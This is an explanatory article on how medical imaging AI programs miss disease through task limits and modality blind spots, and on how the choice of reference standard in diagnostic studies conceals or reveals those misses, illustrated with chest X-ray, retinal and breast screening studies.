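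The harm from a missed alert also depends on which artery is blocked. *Reperfusion Therapy in ESCAPE-MeVO Trial Participants* (2026) cites a randomized trial that found no benefit from adding thrombectomy to usual care for medium-vessel strokes. So a late alert may, on average, do less harm for these strokes than for an M1 blockage, although some patients with medium-vessel blockages may still benefit from the procedure. A missed alert for a blocked basilar artery is more worrying. Blockages at the back of the brain often cause nonspecific symptoms, and doctors sometimes overlook them, so an alert would be especially useful for these patients.

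### What a missing alert can mean

Suppose two dizzy, unsteady patients arrive at a hospital that uses the M1-only program, and the neurologist gets no alert for either. One has a blocked basilar artery, which is plainly visible on the CT angiogram. The other has a blocked artery deep in the brainstem, too narrow for CT angiography to show.

A radiologist who opens the first patient's scan will probably see the blockage. The hospital can protect similar patients by making sure someone reads these scans quickly, or by buying a program that covers the basilar artery. Neither step would help the second patient, who needs a different test, such as an MRI scan that shows the damaged tissue.

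If the hospital confuses the two, it may lose time by ordering an MRI for the first patient when the answer was already on the CT. Or it may buy a program that checks more arteries and expect it to catch the second kind of stroke. The neurologist can usually tell which patient is which from the radiologist's reading, but not from the missing alert.

Software also misses some blockages that are both visible and on the list. *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* compared two programs on 176 consecutive patients in South Korea, 53 of whom had a large blockage. Both programs mainly missed blockages further out, where blood was reaching the artery beyond the clot by another route. This blood carries dye, so the artery no longer appears to stop at the clot. Expert neuroradiologists still identified these blockages, so the misses are model errors, though the signs on these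 scans are weaker than usual. *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software* lists short blockages and errors in tracing the vessels among the most common reasons for a miss.

Sometimes the program produces no result, as happened with 227 scans (7.5%) in the study by Andersson and colleagues. Unless the software reports the failure, a doctor waiting for an alert cannot tell such a scan from one that the program analysed and did not flag.

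### Whether products that cover many findings close the gap

One could reply that task limits will disappear as makers put more findings into one product. Aidoc's move from M1 to a dozen stretches of artery supports this, and makers have since gone much further in other parts of the body.

In January 2026 the FDA cleared Aidoc's CARE Multi-triage CT Body, which flags eleven findings:

- inflammation or infection: diverticulitis, appendicitis, and abscesses in the abdomen or pelvis
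- blockages: of the small bowel, of the large bowel, and of the urinary tract by a kidney stone
- injuries: to the spleen, liver or kidney, and fractures of the pelvis
- bowel damage from poor blood supply, or gas in the bowel wall

The program accepts CT scans of the chest as well as the abdomen and pelvis, yet none of the eleven findings is in the chest. Aidoc has a separate device for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and another for pneumothorax, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysms and shoulder injuries. A hospital that installed only the eleven-finding device would get no alert for an aortic dissection, even on a scan that showed it clearly. The list also contains no cancers, so the pancreatic tumours that PANDA looks for are outside this device's task.

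Checking for more findings also produces more false alarms. Aidoc tested the program on 1,769 existing scans from six American sites, according to Innolitics. AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system* gives the company's averages as 97% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The 98% applies to each finding separately. If false flags for the eleven findings occurred independently, about 20% of patients with none of these conditions would get at least one, since 0.98¹¹ is about 0.80. The share would be lower if the same scans tend to set off several false flags.

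Another way to widen the task is to look for the damage a stroke causes instead of the blocked artery. The Australian company Harrison.ai obtained clearance for such a program in March 2026. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Clearance for Acute Infarct Triage on Non-Contrast CT Brain* (2026), the company argues that existing products check only one or two of the regions that the brain's arteries supply. Dead tissue can appear in any of them, so the program does not depend on a list of arteries. But it works on plain CT, which gives it poorer data than CT angiography would, and the company itself calls fresh damage one of the hardest findings to identify on plain scans.

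The longest list belongs to a2z-Drafter, which covers 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. Its American maker, a2z Radiology AI, announced the software's European certification in November 2026. The company does not sell it in the United States, where the FDA has not cleared it, and still expects a doctor to review the complete scan.

In the same month the FDA cleared a smaller product from the company, a2z-Omni-Triage, for nine findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. It is a2z's third cleared device for that region, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026). SimonMed, an imaging chain that is installing the software, says the three devices cover 26 findings in total. Hall's *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (2026) lists bowel perforation, pneumothorax,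 and moderate or severe hydronephrosis (a kidney swollen with trapped urine) among the nine. Mild hydronephrosis is still outside the task. Pneumothorax is now part of the task, but a CT of the abdomen usually includes only the lowest part of the lungs. The program may find air there, but it cannot detect a small pocket higher up, outside the scan, so for a patient with only that pocket the limit is now the modality rather than the task.

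## How the choice of reference standard hides or reveals misses

Testers can count a miss only if their reference standard identifies the patient as ill. For qXR-PTX-PE, the chest X-ray program for collapsed lungs, the standard was the judgement of three radiologists who read the same X-rays that the program analysed. If a patient had a pocket of air that none of the radiologists could see, Qure.ai would have recorded the patient as healthy and counted the program as correct if it flagged nothing. The program's sensitivity of 94.5% therefore applies only to collapsed lungs that radiologists can see on an X-ray.

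A system's modality blind spot is the set of conditions, or forms of a condition, that it misses because its input data cannot show them. Labels made from the same images have much the same blind spot, so these misses don't appear in the results.

### An example with 10,000 people

Suppose a program screens 10,000 people by chest X-ray for a lung disease that 100 of them have. The disease is visible on the X-rays of 80 of the 100, and radiologists recognise it every time. It is not visible on the X-rays of the other 20. The program flags 72 of the 80 visible cases. It also flags 10% of everyone else, which means 990 of the 9,900 healthy people and, by chance, 2 of the 20 hidden cases.

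One research team gives everyone a CT scan, which in this example finds all 100 cases. A second team relies on radiologists' readings of the X-rays to decide who is ill.

| | CT in everyone | Radiologists read the X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| People counted as ill | 100 | 80 |
| Of these, flagged | 74 | 72 |
| Sensitivity | 74% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Unflagged people | 8,936 | 8,936 |
| Of these, counted as ill | 26 | 8 |
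| Residual risk | 0.29% | 0.09% |

The second team classed the 20 hidden cases as healthy, so it counts the 18 unflagged ones as correct results and the 2 flagged ones as false alarms. The program flags hidden cases at the same rate as healthy people, so specificity stays at 90% and the second team's results show no sign of a problem.

An unflagged person's real chance of having the disease is about 1 in 340, while the second team would report about 1 in 1,100. An unflagged X-ray lowers the chance of having the visible form from 0.8% to 0.09%, but the chance of having the hidden form stays at 0.2%.

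Overall sensitivity is the average of the sensitivities for each form of the disease, weighted by how common each form is among the ill:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

If half of all cases were hidden, the true figure would be 50%, but the second team would still report 90%. A reader who knows from other research what share of cases is hidden can use this calculation to correct a published figure, assuming the program flags hidden cases no more often than healthy people.

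That assumption can be too pessimistic. Suppose a better program picks up faint traces that radiologists overlook and flags 12 of the 20 hidden cases. Its true sensitivity is 84%, but the second team would again report 90% and would count the 12 extra detections as false alarms. If Cao and colleagues had used radiologists' readings of plain CT as the reference standard, they could not have found that PANDA recognised more pancreatic cancers than radiologists did.

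### The same X-rays judged by different standards

A Korean study measured how much the reference standard matters, using data from real patients. *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial program, Lunit's Insight CXR, on chest X-rays from 5,887 people at three health screening centres who had also had a chest CT within a month of the X-ray. Three radiologists, guided mainly by the CT scans, identified 618 people with an abnormality that called for further tests or treatment. Three other radiologists then examined the X-rays of those 618 people. At least one of them saw an abnormality in 405 cases, and 227 cases met the study's definition of clearly visible.

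| Who counts as ill | People | Sensitivity | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormality found with CT | 618 | 70% | 4.6% |
| At least one radiologist also saw it on the X-ray | 405 | 83% | 1.7% |
| Clearly visible on the X-ray | 227 | 90% | 0.6% |

The program, its threshold and the X-rays were the same in every row. (For the last row the paper gives a sensitivity of 83.3% in its text and 89.9% in its table. Only the second figure fits the other counts.)

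The 70% reflects more than what an X-ray can show. About two-thirds of the 618 people had a kind of abnormality that Lunit had not designed this version to find, such as widened airways, so many of the misses were probably task limits. The radiologists who used the CT scans also had to draw a box around each abnormality on the X-ray, so the 618 may not include people whose only lesions were invisible on it.

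The counts imply that the program flagged about 96 (45%) of the 213 people in whom no radiologist saw anything on the X-ray, compared with 26% of the people without an abnormality on CT. The X-rays may have shown traces that the radiologists overlooked, or these people may have had other, harmless changes that the program flagged.

The large public image collections that researchers use to train and test such programs also usually take their labels from X-ray readings. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, examined four of these collections, with about 870,000 images in total. Software had extracted most of the labels from radiologists' X-ray reports, and it sometimes misread the reports. It labeled one patient "pneumonia" because the report used the word while ruling pneumonia out.

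Rafferty and Rajan want radiologists to check such labels. Their checks would correct the misread reports, but a patient whose disease radiologists cannot see on the scan would still be labelled "healthy". A program trained on those labels learns to treat any faint trace of the disease as normal. PANDA's developers avoided this by copying tumour outlines from scans with dye.

Tuberculosis shows the mismatch clearly because it is a bacterial infection that doctors confirm in the laboratory. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* used radiologists' reports as the standard for nine categories, including tuberculosis, so a patient with the infection and a normal-looking X-ray would count as healthy. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a trial in clinics with few radiologists, also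 relies on radiologists, two of whom read the X-rays. But it labels positive images "suggestive of pulmonary TB", which is a claim an X-ray can support.

### Other ways to find the ill, and their biases

Researchers can look for hidden cases by using a second modality, taking tissue samples, or waiting to see who falls ill. The table applies these methods to the 10,000 people in the example.

| How the team finds the ill | Cases counted | Reported sensitivity |
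|---|---|---|
| CT in everyone | 100 | 74% |
| CT only in flagged people | 74 | 100% |
| CT in flagged people and a random half of the rest, without correction | 87 | 85% |
| Tissue samples wherever the X-ray looks suspicious to a radiologist | 80 | 90% |
| CT in flagged people, one year of registry follow-up for the rest | 95 | 78% |

Scanning everyone with CT gives the right answer here only because the example assumes a perfect CT. A real second test misses some diseases too. For instance, a chest CT without dye would usually miss a clot in the lung arteries.

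CT also finds many harmless abnormalities. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 183 people had a benign nodule, the most common diagnosis, while 24 had cancer. Counting each overlooked nodule as a miss makes a program look more dangerous than it is.

Also, few people have both a chest X-ray and a chest CT unless a doctor is already worried about them. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) covers 940 patients in Turkey and Bulgaria whose doctors had ordered both. Almost half had at least one of the seven abnormalities the program looks for, visible on the X-ray and confirmed by CT. A residual risk measured in such a group doesn't apply to people who come for a routine X-ray.

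Basar and colleagues then reintroduced part of the original fault by counting a CT abnormality as a case only if they judged that a reader could reasonably have identified it on the X-ray. They treated every nodule under 6 mm as invisible. An invisible abnormality counted as a correct result if the program missed it and as a false alarm if the program flagged it.

The researchers explain this choice openly and have a good argument for it. If CT alone were the standard, the program would be marked wrong for missing abnormalities that nobody could report from an X-ray. Leaving those out gives a fairer measure of model error, but it doesn't show what an unflagged patient may still have. The researchers warn against using their high negative predictive values to rule out disease. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who don't have the condition, or one minus the residual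 risk. For pneumothorax it was 99.8%, although the program missed 2 of the 21 visible cases. A program that never flagged anyone would have scored 97.8% on the same patients, because so few had a pneumothorax.

Ordinary care resembles the table's second row, since doctors tend to order a CT when an X-ray looks suspicious. The team finds the 74 flagged cases but cannot find the other 26, so the program appears to catch every case. Statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when the result of the test under study influences who gets the reference test.

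Scanning a random half of the unflagged people would turn up about 13 more cases. Counting only these as misses gives 74 out of 87, or 85%, which is still too high. Because only half of the unflagged people were scanned, the team can double the 13 to 26 and recover the true 74%. This works only if the people scanned are chosen at random. If doctors choose the unflagged patients who are coughing up blood, they will find more than 13 cases, and doubling will overstate the number of misses.

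NICE, which advises the English health service on new technology, faced this problem when it planned research on AI for chest X-rays. Its *Approach to evidence generation* suggests that a study could look for missed cancers among people whom doctors did not refer for CT, but says that the estimate would be biased. Verification bias can also be harder to spot. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, one radiologist set the reference standard from the X-ray plus any CT scans, laboratory results and history on file. That must have caught some disease that the X-rays did not show, but mainly in children whose doctors had been worried enough to order more tests.

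A tissue sample is the surest way to tell whether a particular spot is cancer, but someone has to find the spot first. If doctors take samples only where the X-ray looks suspicious, they never sample the 20 hidden cases. The study then reports the same 90% as when radiologists' readings were the reference standard, though the diagnoses are more certain. Healthy people rarely have tissue taken, so researchers have to confirm their health in another way, such as the follow-up used for PANDA.

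A team of specialists often diagnoses lung cancer from scans, tissue and the course of the illness together. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports a study that used such diagnoses as the reference standard to compare seven chest X-ray programs on 5,235 consecutive patients. It reports that 1.4% of patients had lung cancer "with a visible tumour". If the researchers counted only those patients as cases, the programs' sensitivity would leave out cancers without a visible tumour, even with this strong standard.

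With follow-up, researchers later check a disease registry to see which unflagged people have been diagnosed. Breast screening programmes do this when they count interval cancers. The last row of the table assumes that 16 of the 26 missed cases are diagnosed within a year, while the other 10 grow too slowly for anyone to notice by then. Meanwhile, 5 people who were healthy on the day of the X-ray develop the disease. The team counts 21 misses, 5 of which the program could not have avoided, and reports a sensitivity of 78%. If it waits longer, it will find more of the slow cases but also count more new ones. Missing slow cases raises the measured sensitivity and counting new ones lowers it, so the errors may cancel, but the team cannot tell from the registry whether they have.

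### Depth scans in the IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR, the retinal program mentioned earlier, looks for damage from diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on people with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. The program's maker, IDx, paid for the trial. Clinic staff with four hours of training took two ordinary photographs of each eye for the program. A certified photographer then took stereo photographs, which are paired so that a reader can judge depth. These covered more than twice as much of the retina. The photographer also measured retinal thickness with optical coherence tomography. Readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these images without knowing the program's results.

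The main result used only the stereo photographs as the reference standard. Of 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the program flagged 173 of them. After a statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. Partly on this evidence, the FDA authorised IDx-DR to give results without a doctor reading the images, the first such authorisation in any field of medicine.

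The thickness scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people. The expert readers had recognised swelling in only 6 of them from the stereo photographs. The program, IDx-DR, flagged 16 of the 19, and the trial's counts for sight-threatening disease imply that these included 10 of the 13 whose swelling the readers had missed. But a flag means only that the eye has more than mild disease. The program may have responded to bleeding or fatty deposits in the same eyes, so the trial does not establish that it can detect swelling.

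When Abràmoff and colleagues added the thickness scans to the definition of disease, sensitivity fell from 87.2% to 85.9%. The drop was small because the new figure is a weighted average, and the scans added at most 13 people to the original 198. Even if the program had missed all 13, sensitivity would still have been about 82%.

An almost identical version of the program had reached 97% in an earlier laboratory test. In that test, experts labelled the same flat photographs that the program received, and they could not judge swelling from these unless it had left fatty deposits. Abràmoff and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for the ten-point drop, along with the better photographs used for the trial's reference standard and the trial's less selective choice of patients. All of these changed at once, so the drop cannot be attributed to the old labels alone.

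The trial also shows a simple way to deal with missing reference results. The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 people, so the researchers recalculated the results as if the program had been wrong about all 40, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%. This worst-case calculation is informative when few people lack a reference result. For the team in the example that scans only flagged people, 8,936 results are missing, so the calculation would show only that sensitivity is between 1% and 100%.

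### Unremarkable chest X-rays in Denmark

In Denmark, the radiologist Louis Plesner and his colleagues studied whether software could report chest X-rays without a radiologist when they showed nothing of note. For *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), they collected consecutive X-rays from adults at four hospitals in January 2020. They used a version of Annalise Enterprise that covers many more findings than the five described earlier. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, it can detect up to 124 findings, 39 of which the developer considers unremarkable. The supplier rescaled the scores for the other 85 and used the highest as each X-ray's overall score.

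Two chest radiologists set the reference standard by labelling the X-rays, and a third settled disagreements, according to *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America. They called 1,231 of the 1,961 images remarkable and 730 unremarkable. The software correctly cleared 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays when its threshold was set for 98% sensitivity, and 24.5% when it was set for 99.9%.

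RSNA calls the software effective at "excluding pathology", but does not mention CT scans or follow-up in its account of the labels. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, an earlier study by the same Danish group, also used a standard "based on chest radiograph findings". The woman with the clot in her lung arteries could easily have been among the 730, as could a patient with a tumour hidden behind the heart or a broken rib that the X-ray did not show. If the software had cleared their X-rays, the researchers would have counted those results as correct.

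This standard is defensible for the Danish researchers' question, which was whether software could take over some of the radiologists' reports. A radiologist looking at the same X-ray would not see the clot either, so patients with occult disease would be no worse off. But a radiologist who knows the patient's symptoms may recommend a CT even when the X-ray looks clean, and an automatic normal report removes that chance. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* reports that when Plesner's team set the software to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' original reports, it missed critical findings in 2.2% of patients, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists. Plesner suggested that radiologists interpret what they see in light of the patient's situation, which the software does not.

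Even by the study's own labels, the remaining risk is considerable. At the 98% setting, the software would have automatically reported about 410 X-rays as normal, including about 25 (6%) that the radiologists called remarkable. The share is this high because almost two-thirds of all the X-rays were remarkable. At the 99.9% setting, the share drops to under 1%. Neither percentage includes disease that the X-rays did not show. Researchers could roughly count those cases by checking Denmark's national health registries to see how many of the 730 patients were diagnosed with lung cancer or a lung clot in the following months.

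### What STARD-AI asks for

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) adapts a 2015 list of what diagnostic studies should report to studies of AI. According to *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*, another research group's paraphrase of the guideline's 40 items, researchers should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, explain why they chose it and state its cut-offs. These requirements come from the 2015 list. Under a new item, researchers should also report who labelled the data, what expertise the labellers had and how they labelled it.

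To help readers who suspect hidden cases, researchers should also report how they handled missing results, whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the program's results, and how much time passed between the two tests. They should also say how severe the disease was in the patients who had it, and whether the test data reflect the patients the program is meant for.

No item in the paraphrase requires a reference standard from another modality or an estimate of how many ill people the labels missed. Researchers who label chest X-rays by reading chest X-rays can therefore comply fully if they say so and give a reason. Many papers do not yet report even that much. *Reference standard methodology in the clinical evaluation of AI chest X-ray algorithms* (Duncan, Kidd and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of programs for detecting lung cancer on chest X-rays and found that 37%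 did not fully report their reference standard.

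## What breast screening studies have measured

Breast screening gives researchers an unusually good way to count the disease that a test missed. Cancer registries show which women were diagnosed with cancer after a normal-looking mammogram but before their next screening was due. Doctors call these interval cancers. Screening programmes also keep the earlier mammogram, so once radiologists know where the tumour was, they can check whether it was visible on that image.

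Interval cancers are rare. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* reports 0.8 to 3.0 per 1,000 women in programmes that screen every two years. A study of 100,000 women may therefore include only one or two hundred interval cancers, and far fewer in any one category.

### How reviewers sort interval cancers

Reviewers compare the screening mammogram with the diagnostic one, which doctors took when they found the cancer. They then put each case in one of these classes:

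- Reading error: the tumour was visible at screening, and the radiologist overlooked or misjudged it.
- Minimal signs: the screening mammogram shows something faint at the site. Reviewers often split this class by whether the sign could reasonably have prompted further tests.
- True interval: the screening mammogram shows nothing, but the diagnostic one shows the tumour, which presumably grew in between.
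- Occult: neither mammogram shows the tumour. Doctors found it another way, for example by ultrasound.
- Technical error: something went wrong with the picture, such as a breast positioned so that the tumour lay outside it.

The occult class comes closest to cancers that mammography cannot show, but the match isn't exact. If a tumour is visible on neither mammogram, radiologists cannot tell from the images whether it existed on the day of screening. A true interval cancer may also have existed that day but been too small to see.

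*The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a trial in which reviewers classed 42% of 208 interval cancers as true interval, 26% as missed and 32% as occult. Women with occult cancers more often had dense breasts. The share in each class depends on how long researchers follow women after a screen. With yearly screening, new tumours have less time to appear, so true interval cancers should make up a smaller share.

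### The American study of 148 interval cancers

Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance*, started with 184,935 screening mammograms taken at an American university hospital between 2010 and 2019. About a third were tomosynthesis examinations, which combine X-rays from several angles into thin slices so that overlapping tissue hides less. The researchers found 148 women with cancer diagnosed within 12 months of a normal result, and at least three breast radiologists classified the cases.

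They then ran Transpara, a commercial program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, on the old mammograms. It scores each examination from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 8 or higher as a flag. They excluded 17 examinations because of errors, which left 131.

| Class | Share of the 148 cancers | Flagged by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Reading error | 17% | 90% |
| Minimal signs that could have prompted action | 26% | 89% |
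| Minimal signs too faint to act on | 22% | 72% |
| Occult | 24% | 69% |
| True interval | 6% | 50% |

The remaining 5% were technical errors. The flag rates for occult and true interval cancers come from UCLA Health's *AI could help improve early detection of interval breast cancers* (2025).

On these figures, the program flagged the examinations for more than two-thirds of the cancers that no radiologist can see on a mammogram. A flag applies to the whole examination, so it doesn't show that the program located the tumour. If a woman had an invisible tumour in her left breast and the program marked harmless tissue in her right, the researchers would count her as flagged, but a doctor who followed up the mark would examine the wrong breast.

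Yu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the program marked the right place. It did in 35% to 68% of cases for the visible classes and in 0% to 50% for the nonvisible ones. Senior author Hannah Milch told UCLA Health that, for occult cancers, the program marked the actual cancer only 22% of the time. If that means 22% of all occult cancers, it amounts to seven or eight women. The extremes of 0% and 50% probably come from the true interval and technical error classes, which had fewer than ten women each.

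*External validation of a commercial artificial intelligence algorithm on a diverse population* (2025), a smaller study from the same hospital, used the same program and cut-off on part of the same pool of mammograms. Radiologists had read 13 of the ordinary two-dimensional mammograms as negative although the women had cancer. The program flagged all 13 but marked the cancer in only 7. Of the other six, it marked the opposite breast in two and the wrong part of the correct breast in two. In the last two, the tumour lay outside the image.

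### How often the program flags healthy women

The 69% flag rate for occult cancers is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same program flags women without cancer. Yu and colleagues ran it only on mammograms of women who went on to have cancer, but the smaller study also included women without cancer. Among those women, the program flagged 10,234 of 26,527 two-dimensional examinations (39%) and 882 of 3,126 tomosynthesis examinations (28%). For a mix of the two examination types like the one in the larger study, the rate would be about 35%.

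The program flagged women with occult cancers about twice as often as healthy women. By the earlier inequality for sensitivity and false alarms, the 34-point difference means the two groups' mammograms differ, even allowing for the small number of occult cancers.

The cut-off was also very lenient. Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) describes another study from the same hospital, which tested two cut-offs on almost the same set of two-dimensional mammograms. When the researchers counted only the highest-risk category, the program flagged 14.0% of examinations and caught 74.4% of the cancers. Adding the intermediate category raised these figures to 41.8% and 94.0%. Radiologists called back 7.2% of the women and caught 88.6% of the cancers. No screening programme could call back four women in ten, so radiologists would have to dismiss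 most of the flags at the lenient setting.

Mammograms also carry information about risk, so a program can flag women with hidden cancers more often than healthy women even if it detects no tumours. RSNA (2025) describes a tool that predicts a woman's chance of breast cancer over three years from her mammogram, partly from breast density. Women with the highest fifth of scores accounted for 222 of 524 later interval cancers, or 42%, about twice the 20% expected by chance.

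UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms*, which summarises a 2026 review, cites a study that included earlier mammograms. Among women who later had an interval cancer, 23.1% had received an AI program's highest risk scores three screening rounds before diagnosis, when many of the tumours probably did not exist yet. The share rose to 39.4% on the last mammogram before diagnosis, when more of the tumours were presumably present.

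The location of a program's marks helps to separate the two explanations, because a general sign of risk doesn't show where a tumour will appear. Some marks will still be in the right place by chance. If a program placed one mark in a random quarter of either breast in 35% of women, about 4% of the women would have a mark in the same quarter as their tumour. The real rate of chance matches would be higher, because tumours and marks both cluster in the upper outer part of the breast and a program can place several marks. Even so, chance seems unlikely to account for all of the 22%. Some of the occult cancers had probably left a trace, but the program marked the right place for far fewer of them than it flagged.

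### Results from other screening programmes

Manisha Bahl and her colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital tested a tomosynthesis program from Lunit, whose chest X-ray software appeared earlier, and counted a cancer as detected only if the program marked its exact site. According to RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*, the program located 73 of 224 interval cancers (32.6%) and 84.4% of 334 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. It also flagged 14.1% of examinations in healthy women whom radiologists had correctly judged negative.

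The 334 cancers were visible, since radiologists had found them. The 224 interval cancers were a mixture of overlooked tumours, invisible ones, and probably some that began after the screening.

A British study by Nanaa and colleagues reported results separately for different types of interval cancer. According to Diagnostic Imaging, an AI program marked the right place in 50% of reading errors and 46% of cancers with minimal signs, but in only 12.6% of those whose screening mammograms reviewers judged negative. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* reports that the program flagged 23.5% of all interval cancers at a specificity of 96%, and 35.2% at 89%. The lower threshold raised sensitivity by about 12 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 7.

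The most detailed breakdown comes from Bergen, Norway. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 interval cancers from a programme that screened about 31,000 women with tomosynthesis in 2018 and 2019. Three radiologists classified each cancer using the diagnostic images and the biopsy site, and the researchers compared the site with the marks of a newer version of Transpara. Their "true negative" class includes every cancer whose site showed nothing that would justify calling the woman back, so it combines true interval and occult cancers.

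| Class | Cancers | Flagged | Marked in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading error | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Minimal signs, significant | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Minimal signs, non-specific | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| True negative | 19 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 46 | 27 | 16 |

The program marked 11 cancers in the wrong place, and 6 of those were true negatives. Among true negatives, a flag was nearly always a coincidence or a general sign of risk. The one exception was a 63-year-old woman whose mammogram got the highest score. Two years later, doctors found an early, non-invasive cancer 15 mm across at the spot the program had marked.

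The rate of one in 19 comes from a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 25%. Many of these tumours may also have been absent at screening, since doctors diagnosed 17 of the 19 more than a year later. Only two of the 46 cancers were still invisible on a mammogram at diagnosis. The study therefore gives good evidence about overlooked cancers but very little about cancers that mammography cannot show.

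A Swiss study, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), used a different program and more cautious reviewers. The researchers did not tell the three radiologists where any tumour was, and they mixed in 90 normal mammograms so that the radiologists could not assume every picture contained a cancer. Of the 119 interval cancers that the program could also analyse, the radiologists judged 37 potentially missed and saw no abnormality worth pursuing in the other 82. The researchers had no diagnostic mammograms, so they could not separate occult cancers from true interval ones.

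The program, ProFound AI from iCAD, gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100. It gave a score of 50 or more to 51.4% of the potentially missed cancers, 13.4% of the cancers that readers could not see, and 13.4% of a reference group of women without cancer. At this threshold, the program flagged the cancers that readers could not see no more often than it flagged healthy women, as one would expect if the mammograms held no trace of those cancers.

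The exact match is partly luck. With 82 cancers, the true rate could be from about 8% to 22%, and the reference figure comes from iCAD rather than from Swiss women. Subelack and colleagues used only the scores and did not check where the program had placed its marks, so a few of the 11 high scores in this group could reflect tumours that the program had found.

### Cancers marked where radiologists saw nothing

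Two studies seem to contradict these results. The earlier Norwegian one, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), examined 120 interval cancers on two-dimensional mammograms with an older version of Transpara. The reviewers classed 56 of them as true negative. Transpara had marked the right place in 37 of those 56 (66%), compared with 1 of 19 in Bergen.

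The gap comes mainly from how the researchers chose their cases. Of 305 interval cancers, they reviewed only those the program had given its top score of 10. They did not sort the other 183, which had lower scores, into classes. In the Bergen study, 15 of the 29 cancers with lower scores were true negatives. If the same share held among the 183, there would be about 95 more true negatives, and the program would have located roughly a quarter of all the true negatives at its top score.

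In 13 of the 37 "true negative" cases that the program marked correctly, the reviewers could see something at the tumour site but did not think it worth pursuing. They could also see the program's marks while judging whether each one matched the tumour, which may have made them more willing to accept a match.

The positions of the marks are a further reason for caution. Screening takes two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle. Among correctly marked cancers that were true negatives or had only non-specific signs, 21% had a matching mark in both views, compared with 79% for cancers that radiologists had found at screening. A mark in only one view is more likely to be a coincidence and is harder for a radiologist to act on.

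For 7 of the 93 correctly marked cancers, the reviewers could see nothing even on the diagnostic mammogram. These cancers were strictly occult, yet the program had marked the right place on an earlier image. The results do not show how many other occult cancers it missed.

The Korean study, *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022), is a more direct test. It included 1,890 patients whose breast cancer was confirmed in Seoul by ultrasound-guided biopsy. In 128 of them, a radiologist had seen no sign of cancer on the mammogram. Because these patients had been diagnosed recently, the tumour was probably already there when the hospital took the picture, which largely removes the main doubt about interval cancers.

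Lunit's mammography program flagged 49 of the 128 and marked the cancer in 40 (31% of the 128). In 33 of those 40, the mark matched in both views, which makes coincidence much less likely than in the Norwegian cases. Of the nine wrong marks, four fell on uneven glandular tissue and two on a picture with faulty brightness. Another fell on a lymph node to which the cancer had spread, so the program had found cancer but not the original tumor.

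Some of the 128 cancers labelled occult might instead have been reading errors or minimal signs under the classes above. Each label came from a single reading by one of six specialists, and no panel reviewed the image again once doctors knew the tumour's location. The study also included no healthy women, so it could not measure how often the program flags a normal mammogram from this hospital. At least one author is affiliated with Lunit.

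The patients also differed from those in an ordinary screening programme. Those whose cancers the program located were 44 years old on average, and 70% had extremely dense breasts. Nearly half had a lump they could feel, compared with 11% of those whose cancers it missed. Staff sometimes tape a small metal marker to the skin over a lump, and at least one picture in the paper shows one in the same part of the breast as the area the program marked. The program could have used these markers as a shortcut in some cases, though not in the 21 women without symptoms, whose cancers doctors had found by screening ultrasound.

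Even if the result is taken at face value, the program missed most of these cancers. It located 39% of the 128 at the lowest cut-off its display allowed. MRI showed the tumour in 93 of the 96 women who had that scan, and all of these cancers had been visible enough on ultrasound for doctors to guide a needle to them. Using a different type of scan therefore helped far more than lowering the cut-off on the same mammograms.

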